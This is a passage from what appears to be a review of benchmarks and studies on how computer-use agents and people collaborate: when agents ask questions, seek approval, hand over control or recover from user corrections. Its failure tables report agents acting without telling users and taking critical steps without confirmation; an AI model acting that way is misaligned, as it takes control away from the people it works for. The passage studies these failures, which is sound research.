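| Tabular, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% / 94.6% | 0.358 / 0.365 | 0.36 / 0.35 |

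The collaborating agents did better in all six rows when only delivered work is counted. When undelivered work is counted too, as in the last column, their advantage holds for the related-work task but disappears for tabular analysis and for GPT-4o's travel plans.

The task design also partly explains the travel result. The grader checks whether the plan meets the traveller's budget and special requests, which a collaborating agent can ask about but the autonomous agent never learns. The result shows the value of that information, but a longer first instruction could have supplied it just as well.

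Shao and colleagues suggest that teams delivered less because poor communication and coordination kept some from finishing within the step limit. This doesn't fit their count of how often agents used all 30 actions. GPT-4o with planning never reached that limit in travel planning, yet more than a quarter of its sessions ended with nothing in the document. When writing related-work sections, it reached the limit in 25% of sessions but delivered 97% of the time. The simulated user can end a session at any time, so some deliveries may be missing because it quit before the agent had written anything.

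### Results with live people

For the live condition, Shao and colleagues recruited 99 people who had relevant expertise or a real need for one of the tasks. These participants completed 150 sessions, 50 per task, with the GPT-4o planning agent. Real tools such as Google Maps and a scientific paper search replaced the fixed databases.

At the end, each participant compared the joint result with one that the autonomous agent had produced from the initial request.

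| | Travel | Related work | Tabular analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the joint result | 86% | 66% | 74% |
| 95% confidence interval | 76–96% | 53–79% | 62–86% |
| Satisfaction with the collaboration, out of 5 | 3.78 | 3.06 | 4.06 |
| User actions that changed the workspace directly | 24% | 32% | 21% |

These margins are large, but the judges had just spent a session shaping one of the two documents and may have preferred it partly because it was theirs. The autonomous agent also had less information, since it saw only the opening request. Outside judges could assess the quality of both documents more neutrally, but they would know less about what each participant wanted.

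Satisfaction was lowest for the related-work task, where participants often had firm views on how to organise the papers. They had to give step-by-step directions and made the largest share of direct edits. In tabular analysis, the agent wrote and ran most of the code while participants thought of new questions. The division of labour was clearer there, and participants liked it more.

### Where simulated and real users differ

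The same GPT-4o agent worked with both live and simulated users, so its results can be roughly compared. Every session with live users produced an output, across all tasks, compared with 73.5% of travel sessions with the simulator. Shao and colleagues attribute the perfect rate to participants who made sure the task got done. The requests and search tools also differed, but a 26-point gap is a good reason not to treat a simulated delivery rate as a forecast for real teams.

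Quality was much closer for related-work sections, the only task rated automatically in both conditions. The sections scored 0.658 with the simulated user and 0.660 with live users. The live users rated their own sections slightly lower, at an average of 0.604 on the same 0–1 scale.

In one task, the initiative was also split less evenly with the simulator than with live users. Shao and colleagues scored how evenly the two sides took the initiative in conversation, from 0 (one side did all the leading) to 1 (an even split). The travel scores were almost the same, at 0.90 simulated and 0.88 live. In tabular analysis, the score was 0.40 with the simulator and 0.74 with people, so an agent tuned on the simulator could adapt to a less even split than it would have with people.

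Crowd workers who read the transcripts judged the simulator's behaviour plausible in about 90% of sampled sessions. Others compared pairs of sessions, one with a simulated user and one with a real user, and called them indistinguishable 26% of the time. When they did choose, they identified the simulated user correctly in 56.9% of cases, which wasn't significantly better than chance.

A simulated user can produce a believable transcript and still give up too early or never make an awkward request. Researchers who use a simulator to compare agents mainly need to know whether it ranks them in the same order as live users would. Collaborative Gym can't show this because only one agent worked with live people.

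### What went wrong in the collaborations

Shao and colleagues read all the live sessions and listed 26 kinds of failure in five categories. Three authors then labelled 150 live and 150 simulated sessions. A session can have several failures, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Category | Example | Live | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Acting without telling the user | 65% | 80% |
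| Situational awareness | Asking again for something the user has already said | 40% | 47% |
| Planning | Repeating or skipping a step | 39% | 43% |
| Awareness of the environment | Accepting a request that the tools can't fulfil | 28% | 13% |
| Personalisation | Ignoring the user's preferences later in the session | 16% | 11% |

The kinds of failure rank similarly by frequency in the two conditions, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across the 26 kinds, where 1 would mean the same order. A developer deciding what to fix first could therefore learn a lot from simulated sessions.

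Live and simulated sessions differ mostly in the failures that depend on how the user behaves. Agents accepted infeasible requests in 13% of live sessions and 3% of simulated ones, failed to ask about an unclear request in 11% and 5%, and took a critical step without confirmation in 18% and 8%. A simulator that writes tidy messages and asks for things the tools can do gives an agent fewer chances to make these mistakes. One live traveller typed "wht the best time to visit british museum". Another live user, asked by the agent what to focus on in the data, replied "Demographic factors , other factors and time frame".

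These comparisons involve small numbers, as the 11% and 5% correspond to about 16 and 8 sessions. If the simulated sample included weaker agents than the GPT-4o planner, that would also affect the rates. Still, all three differences are in the same direction, and they concern clarification and control, the main reasons for including a user.

Agents acted without confirming or communicating first in 46% of simulated sessions and 29% of live ones. In their main text, Shao and colleagues describe the 46% as agents ignoring messages, but in their list of failures they define it as acting without confirmation. The annotators probably used the list's definition. The two problems need different fixes, because an agent may read every message carefully and still not say what it's about to do.

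### Does working without turns help?

Twenty travel planners and 20 data analysts tried the GPT-4o agent with strict turns and in its normal version, which has none. In each group, 70% preferred the normal version. Average satisfaction was 3.55 with strict turns in both groups, and rose without them to 3.95 for travel planning and 4.25 for tabular analysis.

Everyone used the turn-taking version first, though, so by the second session they knew the agent and the interface, which could explain some of the improvement. Chance alone would also produce a result of 14 out of 20 fairly often if people had no real preference. Giving half the participants the other version first would have taken no extra effort and made the result easier to trust.

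Shao and colleagues, who don't recommend free-form interaction for everything, expect it to help most when the agent and the user can both edit a shared piece of work and the user wants close control over it. A spreadsheet open on a desktop fits that description, though a computer-use agent and its user may both need the mouse at the same time.

### Live users at a desktop

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the DeskCraft team) lets people bring their own computer tasks. A user chooses Windows or Ubuntu, opens programs or uploads files, and writes an instruction. Two agents, whose names are hidden until after the vote, attempt the task on identical virtual machines. The user watches both runs and votes for one or declares a tie.

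The platform collected 3,418 votes, and the researchers kept 2,201 after removing unsuitable tasks, duplicates and the weakest agents. The votes came from 1,058 people and covered 12 agents. Three new annotators labelled 100 runs to check reliability. Their agreement on preferences was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

When voting, users cared most about whether the agent finished the task correctly. If both agents succeeded, users showed no consistent preference for the one that took fewer steps or less time. Wang and colleagues also examined 100 cases more closely and found that users sometimes chose an agent that had failed but had understood the request, made useful progress or tried to fix a mistake, even though a final-state check would give that agent no credit.

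The agents could ask the user a question by sending a CALL_USER signal. Agents that asked one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. Wang and colleagues conclude that users value a well-timed question but don't want to do the agent's reasoning for it.

This is a plausible reading, but the study only shows a correlation. The researchers single out Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Operator for using questions well, and these agents also completed more tasks than most of their competitors. Claude Sonnet 4 got 52.0% right, compared with 8.6% for GPT-4.1. Some of the apparent benefit of asking one question may therefore come from Claude being a more capable agent. An agent that asks four questions may be stuck on a difficult task that it would have failed anyway. Running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the ability to ask questions would separate these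 explanations.

Live users in the Arena wrote instructions that averaged about 17 words and were often vague, and the resulting ranking of agents differed from OSWorld's. CoAct-1, an agent that can write code and call other software as well as click, had a reported score of 60.1% on a revised version of OSWorld but completed 41.8% of the Arena's tasks correctly. It did well on technical work but often chose the wrong tool for everyday requests. Some of its mistakes happened in code that didn't appear in the screen recording, so users saw the agent fail without seeing why.

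These agents are mostly from 2025, and newer ones may ask better questions. People's reactions to being asked are likely to change more slowly than the agents do.

### Recording professionals at work

*KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, October 2026), a dataset and benchmark, trades live user responses for more realistic work. It contains 115 hours of recordings of 50 professionals from 40 occupations working with AI on problems from their own jobs. The participants included architects, lawyers, engineers and film editors. An earlier project, CollabSkill (Shao and colleagues, 2026), also studies professionals working with agents but assigns them problems from existing datasets. CowCorpus contains recordings of people stepping in while an agent uses the web.

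Each participant planned two problems and worked on each for roughly an hour. They all used Claude, mostly the Sonnet 5.5 model, and could add other AI tools if needed. A video producer might write a script with Claude, generate a voice in ElevenLabs and put everything together in DaVinci Resolve. The recordings capture the whole screen, so they show what participants did with the agent's work outside the chat window.

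Hayati and colleagues paid participants $100 each plus bonuses, at least $5,000 in total, for the sessions. They then turned each recording into a graph of what the person and the AI did and in what order. Claude produced the first drafts, but these had so many wrong labels, times and connections that the researchers often rebuilt them from scratch. Anyone can now reuse the graphs without recruiting participants such as architects.

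#### Adopted, modified or rejected

Two annotators found 692 places where a participant responded to something an AI had produced and labelled each response.

| Response | Count | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 456 | 65.9% | A producer imports an AI-generated track into a video as it is |
| Modify | 132 | 19.1% | An architect keeps the zoning in Claude's floor plan but redraws the lobby and storage |
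| Reject | 104 | 15.0% | A video producer drops a generated clip because its audio is unusable |

This doesn't mean that two-thirds of what agents produce is ready to use. The researchers encouraged participants to consult the agent at least five times in the first session and at every step in the second, so some requests may have been easier than the ones people would make on their own. The annotation guide also limits "reject" to output that the participant explicitly rejects, which would exclude suggestions that someone quietly ignored, although other passages describe a broader rule that includes output nobody used.

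The labels don't always measure quality either. In one case, Claude said that a video-editing feature worked in a browser. The annotators labelled the response "modify", although the user had followed the advice and found that the feature still required the desktop program.

Lawyers modified 41% of the agent's work, while the next highest group, arts and sports, modified 22%. A simulated user with one fixed personality would not reproduce this variation.

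KOLAB also complicates Collaborative Gym's case for working in parallel, because its participants tended to rate the collaboration lower when more of the work overlapped in time (a correlation of −0.24). The overlap may have lowered the ratings, or poor collaboration may have led to more overlap. In one session, the overlap resulted from a delay. A sound designer waited almost 20 minutes for Claude to analyse a video, had finished most of the other work by then, and rated the collaboration 1 out of 5.

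#### What KOLAB asks models to predict

In this benchmark, a model sees part of a recording and answers questions about the person in it. In the recognition task, the clip includes the participant's response, and the model classifies it as adoption, modification or rejection. In the forecasting task, the clip stops when the AI delivers its output, and the model predicts what the participant will do next. In the architect's case, the model sees the request and Claude's floor plan but not the redrawn walls. In two further tasks, the model sees a recording of a whole step and guesses how the participant rated the collaboration and the quality of the output from 1 to 5.

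For the first two tasks, Hayati and colleagues report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Each F1 score combines precision (the share of the model's predictions of that label that are right) and recall (the share of the label's true cases that the model finds). A model that always answers "adopt" is right 65.9% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.265, because it scores zero on the other two labels.

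| Model, video only | Recognition F1 | Forecasting F1 | Forecasting F1 for "reject" | Correlation with satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, subset | 0.713 | 0.513 | 0.235 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.676 | 0.492 | 0.250 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.617 | 0.391 | 0.129 | 0.078 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.587 | 0.383 | 0.172 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.511 | 0.364 | 0.285 | 0.102 |
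| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.337 | 0.235 | 0.274 | 0.130 |
| Always "adopt" | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0 | none |

GPT-6 Astra's forecasting score covers only 349 of the responses because of cost, while Claude's covers the full set. On the same 349, Claude scored 0.533 and GPT-6 Astra 0.511, so the table doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra forecasts better. Hayati and colleagues point out that Claude may also have had an advantage because most of the recordings show its own interface.

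Forecasting rejection was especially hard. A model that predicted "reject" every time would get an F1 of about 0.26 for that label on the full set, slightly better than Claude's 0.250. Claude may still be doing better than guessing, since a model that rarely predicts rejection but is usually right when it does can get the same score. But an agent that misses most rejections would be poor at deciding when to check with the user before delivering something.

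It isn't clear how much better anyone could do at this forecasting. A participant may reject a clip because they've run out of credits to improve it, or change a floor plan because of something a client said last week. These reasons may not be visible when the AI finishes its work. Hayati and colleagues compare the models with a fixed guess. A score from people forecasting the same clips would show how much of the difficulty comes from the task itself.

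Showing the models more of the session didn't reliably help. With video, neither adding up to three earlier steps nor adding the full history significantly improved results. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 0.12 from three earlier steps of chat, but the gain disappeared with the full history. A longer memory may not be enough for an agent to understand its user, at least for this purpose.

#### Predicting satisfaction

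More than half of all satisfaction ratings were 5 out of 5, so always guessing 5 gives an average error of only 0.682 points. With video alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to that, at 0.685, by giving nearly every step a top rating. Its average guess was 4.83 for steps that participants had rated 1 and 4.95 for steps they had rated 5, so a company couldn't rely on it to detect dissatisfied customers.

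GPT-6 Astra had a larger average error, 0.945, but was the best at telling good sessions from bad ones. Even so, its guesses correlated only weakly with the participants' ratings (0.38). Claude's correlation was 0.14. Claude's recognition and satisfaction results may come from small samples. One appendix describes 75 responses and 78 steps, but a table elsewhere compares Claude with GPT-6 Astra on 279 responses.

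Some models improved when they also got the workflow graph and the chat. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash's error fell from 0.800 to 0.589. But people had corrected those graphs by hand after the sessions, and an agent in actual use wouldn't have such a graph.

All of these tasks test whether a model understands a collaboration, not how it would behave in one. The architect responded to the floor plan that Claude drew. Another agent might have drawn a better lobby or asked how visitors would get to the storage room, and the recording can't show how the architect would have responded. Hayati and colleagues hope that an agent able to foresee a rejection would ask a question first, but testing this requires a user who can answer.

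## When the agent asks for help or hands over control

An agent that needs the user can ask a question, request approval for an action, or hand over the action itself. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of all three, in which an employee asks an agent to book a shuttle to work. The agent asks which pick-up spot the employee wants, later has the employee enter the payment details, and gets approval before booking.

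An agent asks questions to get clarification, whereas approvals and handovers give the user control. An approval lets the agent carry out a step it has already chosen. In a handover, the user takes over a step that the agent can't or shouldn't do, such as typing in a card number or solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. These requests also take different amounts of effort from the user. A question may need only a one-word answer and an approval a single click, but a handover requires the user to return to the screen and do the step.

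### A rule for asking or acting

Suppose the agent has a best guess about what the user wants. Let p be the chance that the guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong guess, and c the cost of interrupting the user. Acting on the guess costs p × L on average, while asking costs c. The agent should therefore ask when

p × L > c

This is a simple version of Horvitz's 1999 comparison between acting, asking and doing nothing. Dividing by L shows that the agent should ask when the chance of error is above c / L.

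The museum teaser can supply two cases, with invented numbers. All costs are in minutes of the user's time, and an interruption costs two.

| | Choosing the logo for a draft | Emailing the video to a subscriber list |
|---|---|---|
| Can the user undo it? | Yes | No |
| Chance of a wrong guess (p) | 20% | 2% |
| Cost of a wrong guess (L) | 5 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Average cost of acting (p × L) | 1 minute | 6 minutes |
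| Cost of asking (c) | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Better choice | Act | Ask |
| Ask if p is above | 40% | 0.67% |

The agent should ask about the email, even though it is ten times as likely to be wrong about the logo. An agent that asked whenever it was less than 90% confident would get both cases wrong, because it would interrupt the user about the logo and send the email without checking.

The rule assumes that the agent can estimate its own error rate accurately. If it estimated the chance of picking the wrong list at 0.5% when it was really 2%, it would calculate an expected loss of 1.5 minutes from acting and send the email.

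It also assumes that the user answers correctly. If the user gives a wrong answer with probability q, the expected time lost by asking is c + q × L, so asking is worthwhile only when (p − q) × L > c. If the user had a 1.5% chance of confirming the wrong list, the expected loss from asking about the email would rise to 6.5 minutes, slightly more than from acting. People who approve requests without reading them could easily be that unreliable.

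Some interruptions also bother users more than others. A tenth question annoys people more than the first, and asking three questions in one message probably bothers them less than interrupting them three times.

### How VeriOS decides when to ask

Estimating p and L before every click is difficult. A developer can instead sort situations into types and decide in advance which ones call for a question. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriOS*, did this for agents on phones, tablets, websites and desktops. (HAS-Bench, whose first two authors have the same surnames, is a separate paper.) They collected 622 screenshots, about 60% of which show one of four situations that they call untrustworthy:

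- Information missing: the instruction leaves out something the agent needs.
- Multiple choices: several options fit the instruction.
- Environmental anomaly: a pop-up, lost connection or crash gets in the way.
- Sensitive action: the next step could have consequences that the user should decide on, such as giving an app access to the phone's location.

The other screenshots are normal. For each untrustworthy screenshot, annotators wrote the question the agent should ask and the user's answer. These exchanges cover clarification and approval but not handover, because the user never operates the interface.

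At each step, VeriOS-Agent reads the instruction and the screenshot, then produces a label and an action. The agent must act if the label is "normal" and ask the user a question otherwise. After the user answers, it looks at the same screen again with the question and answer, and then it must act. This prevents endless questions, but it also rules out a follow-up when the answer is unclear.

The agent relies on the label instead of estimating p and L, so it asks the user about a pop-up it could safely close, just as it does about a location request. An earlier agent, OS-Kairos, gives each action a confidence score and hands over to the user when the score is too low. This is closer to estimating p, but it has the same weakness as the 90% threshold above, and Wu and colleagues point out that the user may not understand why the agent stopped.

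VeriOS-Agent comes in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, both trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL models. The test checks whether the agent's action on a single screenshot matches the reference action, and doesn't run whole tasks. The numbers of screenshots in the groups below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Situation | Test screenshots | Qwen2.5-VL-32B before training | VeriOS-Agent-7B | VeriOS-Agent-32B |
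|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choices | 42 | 9.5% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Information missing | 14 | 14.3% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Environmental anomaly | 22 | 36.4% | 77.3% | 81.8% |
| Sensitive action | 27 | 77.8% | 81.5% | 92.6% |
| Normal | 82 | 61.0% | 47.6% | 69.5% |

Across the four untrustworthy situations, the larger VeriOS-Agent chose the right action on 69% of screenshots, compared with 43% for the best of 13 existing agents. Unlike VeriOS-Agent, the other agents probably couldn't use the user's answers, since the Qwen models' scores on normal screenshots are identical to their scores in a separate test without questions and answers. Much of VeriOS-Agent's lead may therefore come from having the missing information, as in Collaborative Gym's travel task.

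The smaller agent was better than the larger one at recognising the situation (80.2% of labels correct against 74.9%) but worse at choosing the action. Existing agents got between 46.5% and 61.0% of the labels right.

Wu and colleagues don't report how often their agent asked needless questions, and the label accuracy only gives an upper limit. The smaller agent mislabelled 37 of the 187 test screenshots. Some of these mistakes may have been harmless, since an agent that mistakes missing information for multiple choices still asks a question. If all 37 mistakes were on normal screenshots, the agent interrupted the user needlessly on 45% of the normal screenshots. The true figure could be far lower, but even an agent that asked needlessly on 5% of screens would interrupt the user once or twice in a 30-step task.

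### Asking too little and asking too much

Agents score low on DeskCraft's clarification tasks and guess in OSWorld 2.0, which suggests that they ask too few questions. Later benchmarks find the same problem in newer models, but also find that many of the questions agents ask are unnecessary.

In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users with different personas give a computer-use agent tasks but leave out some of the requirements. When the task was to find information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarification question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked one in more than 5% of cases. Across all models and tasks, agents asked 609 questions. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about one the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

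Some of the questions about stated requirements were probably useful confirmations. On tasks that required an action, agents asked questions in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the work first, and most of those questions were to confirm. They asked in 16% of cases when the user told them to go ahead. These agents seem much better at following an instruction to check in than at noticing that a request is missing information.

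A relevant question didn't guarantee success either. On information tasks, when agents asked about a missing requirement, they then met it in only 10 of 33 cases. They met the same requirements 61% of the time when working from the original request. In one task, the agent reasonably asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated user personas said 2025 or 2026. The website only had data for 2024, so all four runs failed.

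Agents sometimes ask questions they could answer themselves. *iPrefBench* (2026) gives phone agents a history of the user's preferences, from which they can work out some of the missing details. Between 60% and 77% of the agents' questions were necessary, depending on the agent.

*MemU-Bench* (2026) compares asking the user with looking up the answer. Its tasks leave out details such as the time for an alarm. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B completed 13.6% of the tasks alone, 39.0% when it could ask the user for a clue, and 52.5% with AppMem, the benchmark's own memory system, which also needed fewer extra steps. The users gave only rough clues, to imitate people who have forgotten the details. Asking might have worked as well as AppMem if the users had remembered them.

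When an agent guesses correctly, it is easy to miss that it should have asked the user first. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gives computer-use agents first-person video along with web tasks. Reviewers read 78 successful runs to check whether the agent had enough information when it chose an item. A model listed as Terra passed 23 of 28 clarification tasks, but in 20 of those 23 it apparently chose while at least two items still fitted the request. Random guesses between two items would rarely succeed that often, so Terra was probably picking the more likely interpretation. That may be reasonable when the user can undo the choice.

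### Choosing who should act

To judge a handover, researchers need to know whether the person was better placed to act than the agent, which is often unclear on a desktop. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a maze where they could calculate this exactly.

The model and a person each control a figure in a 5 × 5 maze. They succeed as soon as either figure reaches the exit, and they have ten turns. Only one figure can move per turn, and the model decides which. It has three choices:

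- Move its own figure.
- Give the turn to the person and recommend a direction, which the person can ignore.
- Give the turn to the person without a recommendation.

The model gets the whole maze as text, while the person sees only the area around their own figure. Li and colleagues varied the starting positions so that the model's figure was two steps closer to the exit, the person's was two steps closer, or both had equally long routes. They never told the model who was closer. They also tested how well each model did alone on 50 mazes.

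| Model | Mazes solved alone | First turn to the person: model closer | First turn to the person: equal routes | First turn to the person: person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

Each percentage for first turns comes from 40 games. The three models that could solve the maze alone mostly involved the person when the person had the shorter route. Command R, an older model from Cohere, involved the person often but not selectively, and fewer than half of the directions it proposed led towards the exit. When the person started closer, Command R's team finished 45% of the games, while the GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen teams finished all of them.

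#### Why the overall rate is misleading

Two hypothetical agents each play 120 games, 40 from each of three types of starting position, and both give the person the first turn in 40 games. One does so in exactly the 40 games where the person is closer. The other picks its 40 games at random, so it moves its own figure in about 27 of the games where the person is closer and gives the person the first turn in about 13 of the games where its own figure is closer. Both agents have an involvement rate of 33%, even though the random one chooses the wrong figure about 40 times and the other never does.

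Li and colleagues distinguish such agents with a selectivity score, which is how often the model makes the move itself when the person has no advantage minus how often it does so when the person is closer. The careful agent scores 1 and the random one about 0. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.825 and Command R scored 0.

The same problem affects comparisons between versions of an agent. If a new version consults its user half as often, the rate alone doesn't show whether it has learned to do more of the work or no longer consults the user in cases where it should.

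#### A maze is not a desktop

In the maze, a person's turn counts the same as the model's, so c is effectively zero, and every move can be reversed. The model also knows more than its partner, whereas a user at a desktop usually knows more about what the finished work should look like. No model gave the person the first turn without a recommendation, which makes sense when only the model has the map. This result doesn't show that an agent would be reluctant to leave a layout decision to a designer.

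The evidence is also limited. The four people who played co-wrote the paper, and the prompt referred to the partner as a "teammate" without specifying that it was a person. Command R differed from the other models in more than ability, since it dates from 2024 and ran without step-by-step reasoning. The results link ability with selective handovers in four models, but they don't show that greater ability causes the selectivity.

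### Requests for help in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI, an open-source research system from Microsoft, includes all three kinds of request. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, plans the task and assigns steps to other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. It treats the user as another member of the team. If the user's task is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question before planning, and the user has to accept the plan before work starts.

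During the task, the Orchestrator works from a short written description of the user's role. It can ask the user about unclear tasks, request help when the agents are stuck, and hand over control for CAPTCHAs and similar obstacles, but it is told to try the other agents before asking for help. Mozannar and colleagues developed this wording by trying out the system, because they had no data on the right moments to interrupt someone.

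A separate component called ActionGuard handles approvals. Developers mark each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. In terms of the ask-or-act rule, ActionGuard roughly estimates L but ignores p, so the user has to approve an upload even when it's almost certainly correct.

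#### The simulated-user experiments

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file reading and sometimes code. GAIA checks a short final answer, so it doesn't test editing or other desktop work. The agents used GPT-4o in all three conditions.

| Simulated user | Correct answers | Tasks where the agent asked for help | Requests per task when it asked |
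|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| o4-mini, a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o with a human-written plan for the task | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that even light human involvement can improve results considerably. Requests for help can explain only part of the improvement, because the system solved about 35 more tasks with the human-written plan than it did alone but asked for help in only about 16. The simulated user also commented on the agent's plan before work started and supplied the final answer whenever the agents didn't produce one, which happened in 18% of tasks.

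Those final answers are a weak point in the experiment. The human-written plans often contained the correct answer, so Mozannar and colleagues adjusted the simulated user's prompt to keep the user from revealing it. Their reported leak rate of 6% covers only tasks where the agents produced the final answer, not those where the simulated user, who had the plan, answered in their place.

The result with o4-mini may have a simpler explanation, since using the better model throughout might have worked as well as consulting it. When o4-mini ran the agents itself, with no user, the system scored 42.5% on GAIA's separate test questions, almost the same as GPT-4o's score with o4-mini's help. This is only a rough comparison because the two sets of questions differ.

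Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any time. But a real user may also be busy, and usually won't have a written solution to the task.

#### What 12 users wanted

Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. The participants ran three tasks at once, including a pizza order. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to approve a new plan right after asking for the change themselves. But five wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague. One wanted the agent to ask about budget and diet before recommending restaurants.

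The same system therefore asked for too many approvals and too few clarifications, at least for these participants. Reducing interruptions overall would have fixed the first problem but made the second worse. Two participants preferred to get several questions at once instead of having them spread over the task. Handovers also had problems, as two people ran into CAPTCHAs that still failed when they took over.

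### Noticing that the person needs help

When the person is doing the work, the agent has to decide whether to offer help without being asked. In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell from a screen recording whether a user needs help. They recorded 67.5 hours of 54 novices working on open-ended tasks in ten programs, including Photoshop, Excel and Premiere Pro. The participants described their thoughts as they worked.

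Gemini 2.5 Pro used the recordings and the spoken comments to draft labels, which the researchers then checked. This produced about 1,000 clips labelled by whether the person needed help. The tested models received 32 frames from each clip and no sound. For some clips, the researchers cut out obvious signs that the person needed help, such as opening a search engine.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of its "needs help" predictions that were right | Share of people needing help that it noticed |
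|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.8% | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6% | 83.3% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 74.4% | 35.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.5% | 87.7% | 8.9% |
| Always "needs help" | 66% | 66% | 100% |

Seven of the eight models tested were less accurate than a program that always answers "needs help". These seven mostly missed people who were struggling. The eighth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was slightly more accurate than the program, but it may have had an advantage because it drafted the labels. In a related test, models often mistook frustration or debugging for confident work or deliberate exploration. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

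Accuracy rose sharply when Yang and colleagues told the models what state the person was in. GPT-4o went from 49.7% to 87.8%. But states such as "frustration" and "seeking external help" nearly reveal the answer, and the labels drew on spoken comments that an agent that sees only the screen wouldn't have. Choosing the right kind of help was also hard. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picked the correct one of four options 55% of the time.

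People needed help in 66% of the clips, which is probably far more often than in ordinary work. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results imply that it also predicted a need for help in about 47% of the clips where people didn't need it. At that rate, if people needed help in only one clip out of ten, about five out of six of its offers would be unwanted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would make far fewer unwanted offers, but it would miss nine out of ten people who needed help.

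## When the person interrupts or takes over

Users can also step in without being asked. Suppose the user is watching the agent assemble the museum teaser and notices that the teaser starts with the wrong clip. The user could interrupt by sending a message that the workshop clip should come first, or take over by pausing the agent and dragging that clip to the front. The agent regains control when the user lets it continue.

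The agent then has to work out what has changed. If its next step was to put a title over the first clip, the title would now go over a different clip. And if it checks the timeline against the original instruction, it may decide that the clips are in the wrong order and move them back.

### How InterruptBench interrupts an agent

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a benchmark built from the 165 web tasks in WebArena-Lite, which have programmed checks. The agent works in a browser on a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and a shop management system.

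Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task in three ways. In each version, the user's first request is wrong or incomplete, and a later message puts it right:

- Addition: the first request leaves something out, and the message supplies it.
- Revision: the first request contains a mistake, such as the wrong date, and the message corrects it.
- Retraction: the first request contains an extra condition, and the message drops it.

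The first request and each message together had to mean the same as the original task, so that the original check still worked. Each message also had to change the correct answer and sound like something a real customer would write. Zou and colleagues reviewed all the messages by hand.

DeskCraft interrupts every agent after the same number of steps, whereas InterruptBench adjusts the timing to each agent's progress. In InterruptBench, the agent first carries out the uncorrected request from start to finish. The software then replays that run up to the 60% mark, inserts the message and lets the agent continue. In a 20-action run, the message would arrive after the twelfth action.

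The main score is the share of tasks that the agent completes within k actions of the interruption:

SR(k) = (1/N) × Σ 1[τᵢ ≤ k]

N is the number of tasks, and τᵢ is the number of actions the agent needs after the message to complete task i. The term in brackets is 1 if the agent succeeds within k actions and 0 otherwise. A user who has just corrected an agent and is waiting for the result would care about this number.

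### How well the agents recovered

After additions, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of tasks within 10 actions and 55% within 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about 40% and 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 33% and 38%. The three models from other developers, DeepSeek-V3.1, a Qwen3 model and Mistral Large 3, completed between 22% and 30%. All six models date from 2025, so newer agents probably do better.

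The curves level off after about 10 actions, so most agents that recovered did so by then. A user who has waited much longer might do better to step in again.

Zou and colleagues also ran each task without the correcting message and judged the result by what the user finally wanted. Comparing the two runs of each task shows what the message changed. The table gives the number of tasks with each pair of outcomes for Claude Opus 4.5.

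| Outcome, out of 165 tasks | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed without the message, passed with it | 70 | 86 | 41 |
| Passed both times | 21 | 3 | 44 |
| Passed without the message, failed with it | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Failed both times | 73 | 75 | 74 |

The message rarely turned a success into a failure for this model. Weaker models had more trouble with retractions. Mistral Large 3 passed 21 tasks without the message and failed 10 of those with it. Some of these failures could be due to chance, since an agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next.

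Claude Opus 4.5 passed 50 retraction tasks without being told that the extra condition no longer applied. If every task had required that message, the model could have passed only by luck or by ignoring part of its instructions. Either seems unlikely to explain 50 passes, so many of the extra conditions probably made no difference to the answer.

A further experiment suggests the same problem. The first request contained several errors, and the agent received up to three messages correcting them. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 5% of tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Zou and colleagues conclude that additional updates generally help. But the agent passed 36% of tasks without the third message, which suggests that in many tasks not all three messages were essential.

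### The missing comparison

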